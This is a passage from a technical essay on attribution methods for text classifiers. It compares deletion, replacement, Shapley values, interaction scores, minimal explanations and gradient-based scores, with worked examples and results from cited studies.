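For q = 0.82, the gain is at most 0.20 nats, however much the classifier depends on the phrase. BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.979 in "a good stepping stone", which limits its gain to 0.02 nats. Kim and colleagues use log-odds, which don't have this limit, because the log-odds of a nearly certain label can still fall a long way. In practice, words like "stepping" scored close to zero on that scale too.

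Pham and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the classifier's final layer with random numbers, which should scramble any explanation of its decisions. In a sentence about hot air balloons, the scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three such replacements. Across the film reviews, the scores of 62% of words changed sign under input marginalization, compared with 71% under deletion.

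They also tested whether replacement had any advantage over plain deletion, which Kim and colleagues had left out of their comparison. In one test they removed the highest-scoring 10% of words from every film review and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% when they chose the words by deletion scores and to 76.2% when they used replacement scores, so deletion had found slightly more important words. The other five comparisons of this kind, with more words removed or with substitutes in the gaps, showed no reliable difference. Deletion also agreed better with words that people had highlighted, though this is a test of plausibility. Each method did better than the other when the test removed words in that method's own way, so such tests are a poor way to compare them.

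To save time, Pham and colleagues used only BERT's ten most likely substitutes. This gave similar results on Kim and colleagues' test, but the heat maps made with and without this limit had an average correlation of only 0.72, which weakens the case a little.

Pham and colleagues argue that more natural text did not help because deleting one word does little damage in the first place. It lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on SNLI and 1.1 on the longer texts. Removing about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Replacement did help in that case, and LIME with BERT's substitutes found more important words than ordinary LIME in all their retraining tests.

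The small drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy changes only if the predicted label does, and blanking the comma in "great fun" left the label unchanged but still gave the comma a substantial score. A classifier can keep nearly all its accuracy on damaged texts while many small scores are wrong. This matters much less for phrases with large effects, which are usually the ones an auditor cares about.

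### Nothing, or something else

Deletion and replacement make different comparisons, and recognizing this resolves much of the dispute between them. Deletion compares a word with nothing, while replacement compares it with what a writer would probably have put there. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a review calls a film a "bit" disappointing. Compared with likely alternatives such as "very", "bit" makes the review milder, so it counts against the label "negative", which padding didn't show.

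Replacing a word helps someone choosing between two wordings of an advertisement, who wants to know how one word compares with another, whereas a customer whose message a filter blocked wants a deletion score. The near-zero score for "hot" in "hot air balloons" is correct as a comparison between words, since the rest of the sentence makes "hot" almost certain.

Including the original word when averaging over replacements can hide a classifier's bias from an auditor. Suppose a post reads "During Ramadan, many Muslims fast until sunset", and a language model asked to fill the gap left by removing "Muslims" restores that word with a probability of 0.90. A biased classifier gives "hate speech" a probability of 0.60 for the original post and 0.05 if any other word, such as "people", fills the gap. The expected probability is 0.545, so the replacement gain is only 0.10. Leaving the original word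 out of the average raises the gain to 2.48.

Pham and colleagues considered that correction and rejected it because the alternatives to a word like "hot" have almost no probability and would bring back the unnatural text that replacement was meant to avoid. They are right about "hot", but when a language model gives a word 90% probability, the other 10% still includes reasonable alternatives, and the correction seems worth making. Printing the substitutes beside the score would let readers judge them.

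Jin and colleagues replace the surrounding words instead. They keep the phrase, sample 20 replacements for up to ten words around it, and average the effect of blanking out the phrase in each version. This estimates the phrase's general effect on the classifier. For a BERT classifier, the scores correlated at 0.66 with people's ratings of phrase sentiment, compared with 0.41 for ordinary occlusion. The method is more useful to someone studying a classifier's general behavior than to a customer contesting one decision, because it deliberately removes the influence of the customer's other words.

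### Removing whole grammatical units

Sometimes the best way to avoid a broken sentence is to delete a whole phrase instead of a single word. In "Operating profit rose from EUR 1.94 mn to EUR 2.45 mn," deleting either "EUR" leaves an odd sentence and deleting "from" leaves a worse one, but deleting "from EUR 1.94 mn" leaves a normal sentence.

Buckmann and Hill tried this on financial news in *Improving text classification* (2025), a Bank of England working paper. Their classifier is a logistic regression on the internal vectors of Llama 2, a small language model. They marked the positive and negative words in 30 sentences themselves, then compared their marks with deletion scores. Some words next to an important word seemed to score too high, and they attributed this to broken grammar. So they used a parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, to delete whole grammatical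 units. The scores' rank correlation with the first annotator's marks rose from 0.31 for words to 0.66 for units.

This is evidence that the scores became more plausible, not more faithful. The annotator was one of the two authors, and 30 sentences is a small sample. The improvement may not come from better grammar, because longer units tend to score higher anyway and so stand out more from the noise. Deleting random stretches of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from grammar.

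Buckmann and Hill are cautious about the result. Some of the shortened sentences made no sense or had drifted from the original topic, which made it hard to say what the right score would be. Across classifiers trained on different samples, the scores for units also varied about 30% more than the scores for words. Grammar also limits what can be removed. "Rose" is probably the most important word in the sentence about profits, but deleting it alone leaves the sentence ungrammatical.

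### Necessary words and sufficient words

Replacement can also measure how necessary and how sufficient a single word is for a label. Balkır and colleagues use the sentence "I hate women". A good hate-speech classifier should need the word "women", because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. But the word shouldn't be enough, since most sentences about women are harmless. They therefore give each word two scores:

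- necessity = the probability that the label changes when other words replace this one
- sufficiency = the probability that a text without the label gets it when this word is put in

They estimate both necessity and sufficiency by hiding random sets of words and having a language model fill each gap with one to seven tokens, producing about 100 new texts per word. To measure a word's necessity, they always hide it and calculate the share of new texts that lose the label, giving more weight to texts with fewer changes. To measure its sufficiency, they always keep the word and calculate the share that keep the label, giving more weight to texts with fewer original words.

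BERT worked poorly for filling the gaps because it kept producing the same few common words. Balkır and colleagues instead used a version of GPT-2 trained only on posts without hate speech. Otherwise, the model might have completed a sentence about Muslims with an insult, and the explanation would have attributed the insult's effect on the label to the word "Muslims".

One of their classifiers shows why two scores are useful. In "These women disgust me so much", the necessity of "disgust" was 0.96 and the sufficiency of "women" was 0.30. When "Muslims" replaced "women", the necessity of "disgust" fell to 0.20 and the sufficiency of the group's name rose to 1. The classifier gave both sentences the same label, but in the second the label depended little on "disgust".

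Balkır and colleagues then tested whether such scores predict mistakes on other sentences. They trained six classifiers on three datasets labeled for either hate speech or general abuse, and calculated the scores on openly hateful sentences. The table gives false alarms as the share of neutral or friendly sentences about the group that a classifier flagged.

| Classifier's dataset and labels | Sufficiency of "women" | False alarms, women | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | False alarms, Muslims |
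|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Across these twelve pairs, false alarms have a correlation of 0.95 with sufficiency, 0.76 with SHAP, a common method based on Shapley values, and 0.49 with necessity. This is better evidence than agreement with annotators because it compares the scores with what the classifiers did.

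Low necessity predicted a different mistake, flagging sentences that attack objects, such as one about not being able to stand cauliflower. The Founta classifier for abuse had the lowest average necessity for the two group names and flagged 37% of these sentences. The Vidgen classifier for hate speech had the highest and flagged none.

Sufficiency's figure of 0.95 is less surprising than it looks, because putting "Muslims" into harmless text and counting how often the classifier flags it is very close to the false-alarm test. An auditor who already suspects the word could write fifty friendly sentences containing it and skip the scores. Sufficiency is more useful when she doesn't know which word to suspect, because it covers every word in a sentence. But the quality of the new texts was mixed and fell as the number of gaps grew, so she should read a sample before trusting the result.

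Balkır and colleagues change several words at once mainly to save model runs, since one new text can then count towards the scores of many words. This also helps when evidence is repeated, because if a post contains two slurs, some of the new texts will contain neither.

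## The case for scoring combinations of words

In the restaurant review, removing either complaint alone hardly lowered the probability of "negative", because the other complaint stayed in the text. Filling the gap with other words wouldn't change that. Suppose that the probability falls to 0.20 when both complaints are missing:

| Removed | Probability of "negative" | Log gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
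| nothing | 0.90 | – |
| The food was cold | 0.84 | 0.069 |
| the waiter was rude | 0.80 | 0.118 |
| both complaints | 0.20 | 1.504 |

The two single gains add up to only 0.187 nats, an eighth of the joint gain. The complaints are redundant evidence, because either one is enough for the model to label the review negative. A review with ten complaints could have an almost blank heat map even though nearly every clause supports the label.

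*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case for teams of AI agents. If every agent has an identical clone, removing any one agent changes nothing, so every leave-one-out score is zero.

One-at-a-time removal makes the opposite mistake, giving too much credit, when a label depends on two phrases together. Suppose a classifier gives "Please buy three gift cards and send me the codes" a fraud probability of 0.90. Removing either request lowers the probability to 0.10, since people often ask a colleague to buy gift cards or to send some codes. Each request then has a log gain of 2.20, for a total of 4.39. But removing both requests also leaves a probability of 0.10, so their joint gain is only 2.20, and the separate scores count the same fall twice.

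### Dividing the joint gain

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the joint gain between the phrases. It is a phrase's average contribution when the phrases are added one by one in every possible order. For the review, keep the clause about the view in place and add the two complaints:

| Order | Contribution of the cold food | Contribution of the rude waiter |
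|---|---|---|
| Cold food first | 1.386 | 0.118 |
| Rude waiter first | 0.069 | 1.435 |
| Average | 0.728 | 0.776 |

The complaint that comes first gets most of the credit, and averaging over the two orders removes this advantage. The two Shapley values add up to 1.504, the whole joint gain.

For n phrases, let v(S) be the label's log-probability when only the phrases in the set S remain. The Shapley value of phrase i is

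φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the phrases in S come before i. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) gives the usual argument for this formula, which is that no other score has all of four properties. The scores add up to the whole change, interchangeable phrases get equal scores, a phrase that never makes a difference gets zero, and if v is the sum of two measures, the scores are sums too.

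These properties make the division fair, but Shapley values don't show whether both phrases are needed or either is enough. In the gift card message, each request has a Shapley value of 1.10. If either request alone were enough, so that the probability was 0.90 with one or both and 0.10 with neither, each would still have a Shapley value of 1.10. A customer could get the original message past the filter by dropping one request, but that wouldn't work in the second case. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes the same point about two identical AI models. Each gets a Shapley value of one half, although either could be dropped without loss.

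### Scoring the interaction itself

An interaction score distinguishes the two cases. For phrases a and b it is

interaction = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

A positive interaction means that two phrases have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that their effects overlap. The interaction is 2.20 for the gift card message, −2.20 for the version in which either request is enough, and −1.32 for the two complaints in the review. In a longer text, the interaction between two phrases depends on which other phrases are present, so the Shapley interaction index averages it over all possible selections of those other phrases.

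LIME's linear formula has one weight per word and no term for interactions. Fitting such a formula to the log-probabilities of the four versions of the review, counting each version equally, gives weights of 0.728 and 0.776, the same as the Shapley values. But the formula is off by 0.33 nats for every version, because a sum of two separate weights cannot account for the overlap between the complaints. KernelSHAP, a widely used way to estimate Shapley values, also fits a linear formula, but it sets how much each combination counts so that the fitted weights are the Shapley values.

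Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show what such formulas miss. Methods that give one score per word mark both "never" and "fails" as positive. A reader might conclude that the classifier handles "fails" incorrectly, when it has in fact interpreted the double negative correctly. Hiding only "never" changes the classifier's label to negative.

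The drawback of all these scores is the number of model runs:

| What the analyst runs | 8 phrases | 40 phrases |
|---|---|---|
| The full text, and the text without each phrase | 9 | 41 |
| The same, plus each phrase alone and an empty text | 18 | 82 |
| The full text, and the text without each phrase and each pair | 37 | 821 |
| Every combination | 256 | about 1.1 trillion |

For long texts, software therefore uses a sample of the combinations. It can estimate Shapley values by adding the phrases in a few random orders, and ten orders of 40 phrases take 392 runs. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* puts the minimum at a couple of hundred runs, while *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* says an accurate estimate can need thousands. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fitted linear formulas to samples that would take about 430 to 1,700 runs for a text of 40 phrases.

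Interactions among more than two phrases are even harder to score. A text of 100 phrases contains about 79 million groups of up to five, and methods that score every group become impractical at about 20 phrases. Because only a few groups usually matter, Kang and colleagues can find them with about 20,000 runs. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large group matters, most of the groups formed by leaving out one member matter too. They use this pattern to train decision trees that imitate the language model, then read the interactions from the trees. Their method needs about a tenth as many runs. For question answering, both teams measure how the perplexity of the original answer changes, which extends perplexity gain from single phrases to combinations.

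Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also use trees in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, and correct the trees' interactions by estimating how far they differ from the model's. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than earlier methods with both small and large samples. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 phrases, because for larger inputs it can add more noise than it removes.

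Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, describe a case in which scoring words individually led to the wrong repair. They rewrote the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that one answer was clearly right, but GPT-4o mini gave it only 8% of the time. Estimated Shapley values pointed to individual occurrences of "trolley", yet replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. The interaction method showed that both occurrences of "trolley" acted together with "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the model almost always answered correctly. Presumably it had been responding to the familiar dilemma instead of the changed one. The comparison somewhat favors the interaction method, because its test also changed "pulling" and "lever". A fairer test of the Shapley values would have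 replaced the four words that scored highest.

### Splitting the text where it holds together least

HEDGE, from Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, uses interactions to decide which words belong together. It works as follows:

1. Start with the whole text as one piece.
2. For every place where a piece could be cut, compute the interaction between the two sides.
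3. Cut where the interaction is weakest.
4. Score the two new pieces, and repeat until only single words are left.

HEDGE scores a piece by running the classifier on that piece alone, with padding in place of the other words. The score is the probability of the label being explained minus the highest probability of any other label. It is therefore closer to a test of whether the piece is sufficient for the label than of whether it is necessary.

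Chen and colleagues use the example "a waste of good performance", from a negative film review. LIME highlights "waste". HEDGE gives the highest score to "waste of good", and its tree shows how the rest of the phrase outweighs the praise in "good". To reduce the number of model runs, HEDGE considers only neighboring pieces when it computes an interaction. *PE* (2024) points out that it therefore neglects interactions between words that aren't next to each other. HEDGE could miss the connection between a complaint in a review's first line and the same complaint in its last.

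To compare methods, Chen and colleagues deleted each method's highest-scoring words and measured the average fall in the label's probability. These are the results for short film reviews, where higher is better:

| Classifier | One at a time | LIME | Sampled Shapley values | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.441 | 0.444 | 0.450 | 0.458 |
| CNN | 0.434 | 0.473 | 0.487 | 0.494 |
| BERT | 0.464 | 0.134 | 0.462 | 0.479 |

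HEDGE did best with all three classifiers, but for BERT, the most accurate of them, one-at-a-time removal was close behind and LIME was far worse. On longer reviews, LIME beat one-at-a-time removal by 0.764 to 0.630 for the LSTM and by 0.691 to 0.598 for the CNN, as one would expect if reviewers repeat their verdict in long reviews. For BERT, however, LIME scored only 0.060, against 0.335 for one-at-a-time removal. Removing words in combination doesn't guarantee a better explanation, and how a method samples and fits the combinations matters a great deal.

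### The smallest set of words

Some readers only want to know what would have to change to change the label, and don't need a score for every word. Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* defines an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the label. Minimal means that every word in the set is needed for the change.

They applied this to classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. A classifier stopped labeling one page as adult content when they removed the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Such sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age, which would explain "welcome".

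Assuming the label changes when its probability falls below one half, the restaurant review has only one minimal set, which contains both complaints. The gift card message has two, each containing one request. A customer can act on either explanation directly. The disadvantage is that a set counts only if removing it changes the label. A phrase whose removal lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.51 isn't an explanation by itself, although removing it nearly changes the label.

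Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, look for the smallest set of words whose absence lowers the classifier's average score by a chosen proportion, 15% by default. They make about 3,000 copies of the text, and each word in each copy has a 50% chance of being replaced. They score a set using the copies in which all of its words are missing. A single word is missing from about 1,500 copies, but all the words in a set of ten are missing from only about three, so the scores of large sets are unreliable. In one version they also replace words with others of the opposite sentiment, such as "great" with "awful". This makes influential words easier to find, but it measures the effect of saying the opposite, which is usually larger than the effect of leaving the word out.

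One can also search in the other direction, for the smallest text that still gives the same answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) developed a system for this called BLIP in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. They work with journalists who extract officers' names from some 1.5 million pages of records of police violence and need to check the model's answers without reading whole files. When Lin and colleagues asked three older models to list the sentences behind their own answers, those sentences alone reproduced the answer in only 53% to 74% of cases. BLIP's selections always reproduce it, because the system runs the model on them to check.

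On documents of about 9,000 tokens, deleting sentences one at a time and restoring any whose removal changes the answer would take over 100 times as much computation as answering the question. BLIP first divides the text into about 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance to the question and answer, and keeps just enough of the top blocks to reproduce the answer. It then deletes sentences from those blocks, doubling the number it tries to delete after each success. The computation required is comparable to answering the original question.

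A text that reproduces the answer may still be a poor explanation. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that averages the numbers 1 to 5. The number 3 alone reproduces the answer, but the model used all five numbers. A file can also contain several minimal texts, for instance when it names the same officer in an incident summary and in a court report. BLIP can return more than one.

If three phrases are each enough for a label, a search for the smallest text that keeps the label will find one phrase, but a search for the smallest removal that changes the label will find all three. An auditor who runs both searches can see from the difference that the evidence is redundant.

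### Running every combination

Brom and Weigang avoided sampling by using short texts. They took 1,000 requests to a voice assistant in Portuguese and 1,000 in English, with five possible labels each, and ran the models on every combination of up to eight units. Eight units make 256 combinations, but the typical request needed only 64. The form of KernelSHAP they tested takes 514 runs, so for short texts the exact calculation needs fewer runs than the estimate. Running every combination on two versions of Jev in both languages cost $2.51.

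They also removed words cumulatively, starting with the one that had the highest single-removal score, and plotted the label's probability as a share of its original value. The area under this deletion curve is small if the probability drops early. It was 0.05 for the request about the time difference, where "horária" alone accounted for 0.995 of the label's probability, and 0.998 for the calendar request, where no single removal mattered.

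Brom and Weigang attribute the second result to redundant evidence, but their figures suggest that the label hardly depended on the words. Their formula continues the curve until no words are left, so an area of 0.998 is possible only if the label kept at least 95% of its probability on the empty text. In that case, the label came from the list of options and from what the model had learned about which labels are common.

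The result came from the version of Laya trained further on Portuguese requests, which relied heavily on the options. On an empty text, it chose the same label as on the full request in 42% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance and 27% to 29% for Jev. After the extra training, the labels' probabilities on an empty text correlated at 0.59 with the labels' frequency in the training data, compared with −0.20 before. Shapley values divide up only the difference between the model's output on the full text and on the empty one, so the label preferences it already has on an empty text don't appear in any word's score.

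Single-removal scores were informative on average across all 1,000 requests. In the table, a smaller area means the label's probability fell faster. The last column is the correlation between a label's probability and its area.

| Version of Laya and language | Area, highest scores first | Area, random order | Correlation with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual with further training, Portuguese | 0.631 | 0.790 | 0.25 |
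| Multilingual, Portuguese | 0.490 | 0.675 | −0.38 |
| Multilingual, English | 0.514 | 0.693 | −0.13 |
| English, English | 0.555 | 0.723 | 0.09 |

Removing words by score always lowered the label's probability faster than removing words at random. This is an easy test to pass, because the scores themselves come from the same kind of deletion.

The correlations between a decision's confidence and its explanation's faithfulness differ in sign, so confidence doesn't reliably indicate faithfulness here. With exact Shapley values and a measure that ranks the order of removal against every other possible order, Laya's more confident decisions had slightly more faithful explanations. But as a label's probability rose from 0.5 to 0.99995, the explanation's rank improved by only 4 to 10 percentage points. For Jev, the direction was clear in just one of four cases. An auditor therefore can't find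 trustworthy heat maps by picking the confident decisions.

### Pairs, rankings and planted words

Eight units could interact in groups of any size, and an explanation that listed every interaction would be useless. Brom and Weigang found that few are needed. They fitted a formula with one weight for each unit and one for each pair to the label's log-odds in all the combinations. In the typical request, it explained between 86% and 93% of the variance, depending on the model and language. For a six-word request, the formula has 22 numbers to describe 64 results, so it would explain about a third of the variance even in pure noise. The actual figures are far higher, so single words and pairs seem to be enough for short requests, though they may not be for long documents.

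They also built a version of Laya that adds up separate contributions and has no interactions, so that its explanations would be exact. Its accuracy fell by 29 points in Portuguese and 32 in English.

One experiment compared the methods' word rankings by removing words in the order each method gave and measuring how quickly the label's log-odds fell. Exact Shapley values and HEDGE came first, with no detectable difference between them, and single removal came last or second to last. The Shapley order was better than about 92% of all possible orders for Laya in Portuguese and 93% in English. Replacing words instead of deleting them gave similar rankings of the methods.

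The test suits methods that consider combinations, because it removes more and more words from the same text. Single removal was 5 to 23 percentage points behind the Shapley values, and the gaps were largest for Jev. Jev rounds its probabilities, so most of its single-removal scores were exactly zero, and the order of the words with zero scores was arbitrary.

The clearest evidence that combination scores detect redundancy comes from an experiment in which Brom and Weigang added five invented words to Laya's Portuguese training data. One word determined a label by itself, two were interchangeable signs of a second label, and two determined a third label only when they appeared together. Laya learned all three rules almost perfectly.

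The interchangeable words overlapped as expected in every test request, but the words that should have mattered only together also raised the log-odds by about 2.4 separately, and their joint effect added about 17 more. Brom and Weigang therefore tested the methods only on the interchangeable words. The next table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. In every row except the fourth, the methods used probabilities rounded to two decimals, as Jev returns them.

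| Method of detecting redundancy | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.901 |
| HEDGE | 0.889 |
| Effect of removing a word from the full text, compared with adding it to an empty text | 0.773 |
| Exact interaction terms, without averaging or rounding | 0.632 |
| Bayesian model of single words and pairs | 0.300 |

The comparison in the third row is attractive because it needs only 82 runs for 40 phrases. If a phrase has a large effect alone but a small one when removed from the full text, something else in the text probably has the same effect. In the restaurant review, with the clause about the view kept in place, adding the complaint about cold food gives a log gain of 1.386, but removing it from the full review gives only 0.069.

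### What rounding conceals

The Bayesian model failed here, but Brom and Weigang had built it mainly to estimate how uncertain a word's effect is when a service rounds its probabilities. They tested it on Laya with rounded probabilities, where they knew the true effects. Its 90% intervals contained the true effect of a single removal only 55% to 59% of the time, and the true Shapley value 64% to 72% of the time. Two published methods for estimating the uncertainty of Shapley values did no better overall. Adding error bars to a heat map can therefore make it more misleading when the probabilities are rounded.

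An update to the service can also change the explanation without changing the label. Versions 1.13 and 1.14 of Jev chose the same label for about 99% of requests. But for 10% to 13% of words or spans, the possible ranges of the effect in the two versions didn't overlap, so the effect must have changed.

### Would the label survive without this phrase?

Single removal is still the right way to find out how the label's probability changes without a given phrase. When the complaint about cold food is removed, the model still labels the review negative, with a probability of 0.84. The phrase's Shapley value of 0.728 nats doesn't measure this effect. If it did, the probability would fall to 0.43, which doesn't happen in any version of the review.

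Scoring combinations also worsens the problem of damaged texts. Of the 256 versions of an eight-word request, 163 are missing at least half the words. Pham and colleagues found that removing about half the words lowers a classifier's accuracy much more than removing one. A Shapley value therefore depends heavily on how the model treats fragments that no customer would send.

The choice of method also depends on computing power. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which scores parts of a text to decide which to keep, finds leave-one-out a reasonable choice when computing power is limited and Shapley values better when accuracy matters more. An analyst can start by removing one phrase at a time and do more only if the label is confident but no phrase has a substantial score. The next step is to run the model on the empty text. If the label stays the same, it didn't depend on the words. If it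 changes, running each phrase alone will show whether several of them are each enough to produce the original label. If none is, the label needs some combination of phrases, and searching for a minimal set is worth the extra computation.

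## The case for gradients

Every removal method runs the model at least once for each phrase, and scoring combinations of phrases can take thousands of runs. Anyone who has the model's weights can instead score every token in a text with one ordinary run and one backward pass. The backward pass works back from the output to the input, calculating how sensitive the output is to each number along the way. Developers use the same calculation to train models.

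### From a gradient to a score

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has thousands of entries in large models. The gradient of a label's score with respect to an embedding is a list of the same length. Each entry is the rate at which the score would rise if the corresponding number in the embedding rose slightly and nothing else changed.

Let F be the label's score, e the embedding of one token and g its gradient. If the embedding changes by a small amount d, the score changes by about g · d, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Setting the embedding to zero is a change of −e, which gives

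F(text) − F(text with e set to zero) ≈ g · e

The right-hand side is gradient times input. As Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box*, this is a first-order approximation. It extends the slope at the actual text in a straight line to zero.

Suppose the embedding of "gift" is (2, −1) and the gradient of the log-odds of "fraud" is (0.8, 0.3). The score is 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0.3 = 1.3, so zeroing the embedding should lower the log-odds by about 1.3. A phrase's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, which leaves out any extra effect of removing the tokens together. Some researchers instead use the length of the gradient, called the gradient norm. It measures how sensitive the label is to a token, but it is never negative, so it can't separate evidence for the label from evidence against it.

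The choice of F matters for confident labels. For any change to the text that is small enough,

change in log p = (1 − p) × change in log-odds

At a probability of 0.9999, the gradient of the log-probability is one ten-thousandth of the gradient of the log-odds. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this shrinkage by explaining the label's pre-softmax score.

### Zeroing an embedding is not deleting a word

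When a token's embedding is set to zero, the token keeps its place in the text and the model still processes that position, even though no word has an all-zero embedding. Gradient times input therefore approximates a kind of occlusion that is closer to padding than to deletion.

Gradient times input differs from a deletion score because it makes a linear approximation and because it estimates the effect of zeroing a phrase's embeddings, not deleting the phrase. In Dana's message, deleting "gift card codes" lowers the log-odds of "fraud" by 3.24. Zeroing the phrase's embeddings might lower them by 2.6, and gradient times input might estimate that fall at 1.9. The gap between 1.9 and 2.6 comes from the linear approximation, and the gap between 2.6 and 3.24 comes from zeroing the phrase instead of deleting it. An analyst can measure both gaps on a few phrases by running the model with each phrase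 zeroed and again with it deleted.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accept that an all-zero embedding isn't a valid input for a text model. They defend using it as a baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. This is a reasonable argument for treating zero as neutral, but it doesn't guarantee that a model behaves normally when given zeros.

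### When either input is enough

The straight line fails badly when a label has more evidence than it needs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs:

f(a, b) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

The inputs a and b represent two complaints in a review, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The output is 0 with neither complaint and 1 with either or both. At a = b = 1, removing either complaint leaves the output at 1, so each gets a removal score of 0. The gradient is also 0, because the function is flat wherever a + b is greater than 1. Because of this saturation, neither method detects redundant evidence.

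Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, averages the slope over the whole route from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the route covered so far. In the toy function with a baseline of zero, both inputs equal α. Until α reaches 0.5, the output is 2α and the slope for each input is 1. After that the slope is 0. The average slope is 0.5, so each complaint scores 0.5.

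The two scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). The scores always sum to the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, so if the computed scores don't add up to this difference, the sum needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points for an error within 5%, but 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

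Like Shapley values, integrated gradients give the same scores whether either input is enough, as in the toy function, or both are needed, as in the product a × b:

| Score of each input at a = b = 1 | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. If the output is the smaller of a and b, with a = 1 and b = 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to a, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective, but they prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to inputs with identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in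 advance, so the result depends on those choices.

The choice of baseline is another assumption. If the route in the toy function starts at a = b = 0.5, the output is already 1 there and both scores are 0. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, list zeros, padding, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as possible baselines for text, and warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the model's output is close to zero. A classifier with five permitted labels must give at least one of them a probability of 0.2 or more on any input, including the baseline, so an analyst should show the label's baseline probability next to the heat map.

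With a zero baseline, integrated gradients can still reveal that a model relies on odd cues. Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to a model that predicts what kind of answer a question requires. Most of the highlighted phrases made sense, such as "how many" for a number. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, "charles" counted toward the yes/no answer type.

### One backward pass for any number of words

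The main attraction of gradients is speed. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a single graphics card, an ordinary run of a small model took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds. Scoring 40 phrases by deletion would therefore take about 2.8 seconds if the runs followed one another, while the gradient would take about 0.1 seconds. For a text of 10,000 tokens, deleting each token in turn would take 10,001 runs, while the gradient would still need only one backward pass. However, storing the intermediate results for a long text requires a lot of memory.

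Gradients are fast enough for some studies that would otherwise take too long. For *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig computed 800 million explanations in about 48 hours on eight graphics cards to find which words a model rules out using similar evidence. They left out their removal method because it would have been too slow.

The plain gradient also uses the customer's original message, with no gap, mask or substitute, so the objection to damaged text doesn't apply. An analyst who distrusts both deletion and a language model's predictions has good reason to consider gradients.

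Computing gradients takes a backward pass, which requires the model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI and TypeSafe don't publish the weights of their main classifiers, so an outside auditor would have to rely on gradients that those companies supply, which are hard to check.

### Sudden jumps and artificial sentences

Gradients can also be noisy. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.99, the output and the gradient-times-input score are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01 but the score is 10.01. Many current models use smoother functions, which turn the jump into a steep slope, but a small change in wording can still alter a heat map more than it alters the prediction. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added.

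Integrated gradients handle this example correctly and give a score of 0.01. But the method still depends on dozens of out-of-distribution inputs, because it computes gradients at points between zero and the real sentence. Halfway between them, for example, every embedding is half its normal size, and the model has never seen such a sentence in training.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments with a small Llama model, the gradients were most distorted at the start of the route, near zero, where they were large and fell mostly on the first few tokens. Language models often attend heavily to the beginning of a text whatever it contains, a pattern known as the attention sink. Further along the route, function words such as "and" often scored highest. When the model predicted that a person was "liberal", the plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients obscured that word and took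 about 100 times as much computation.

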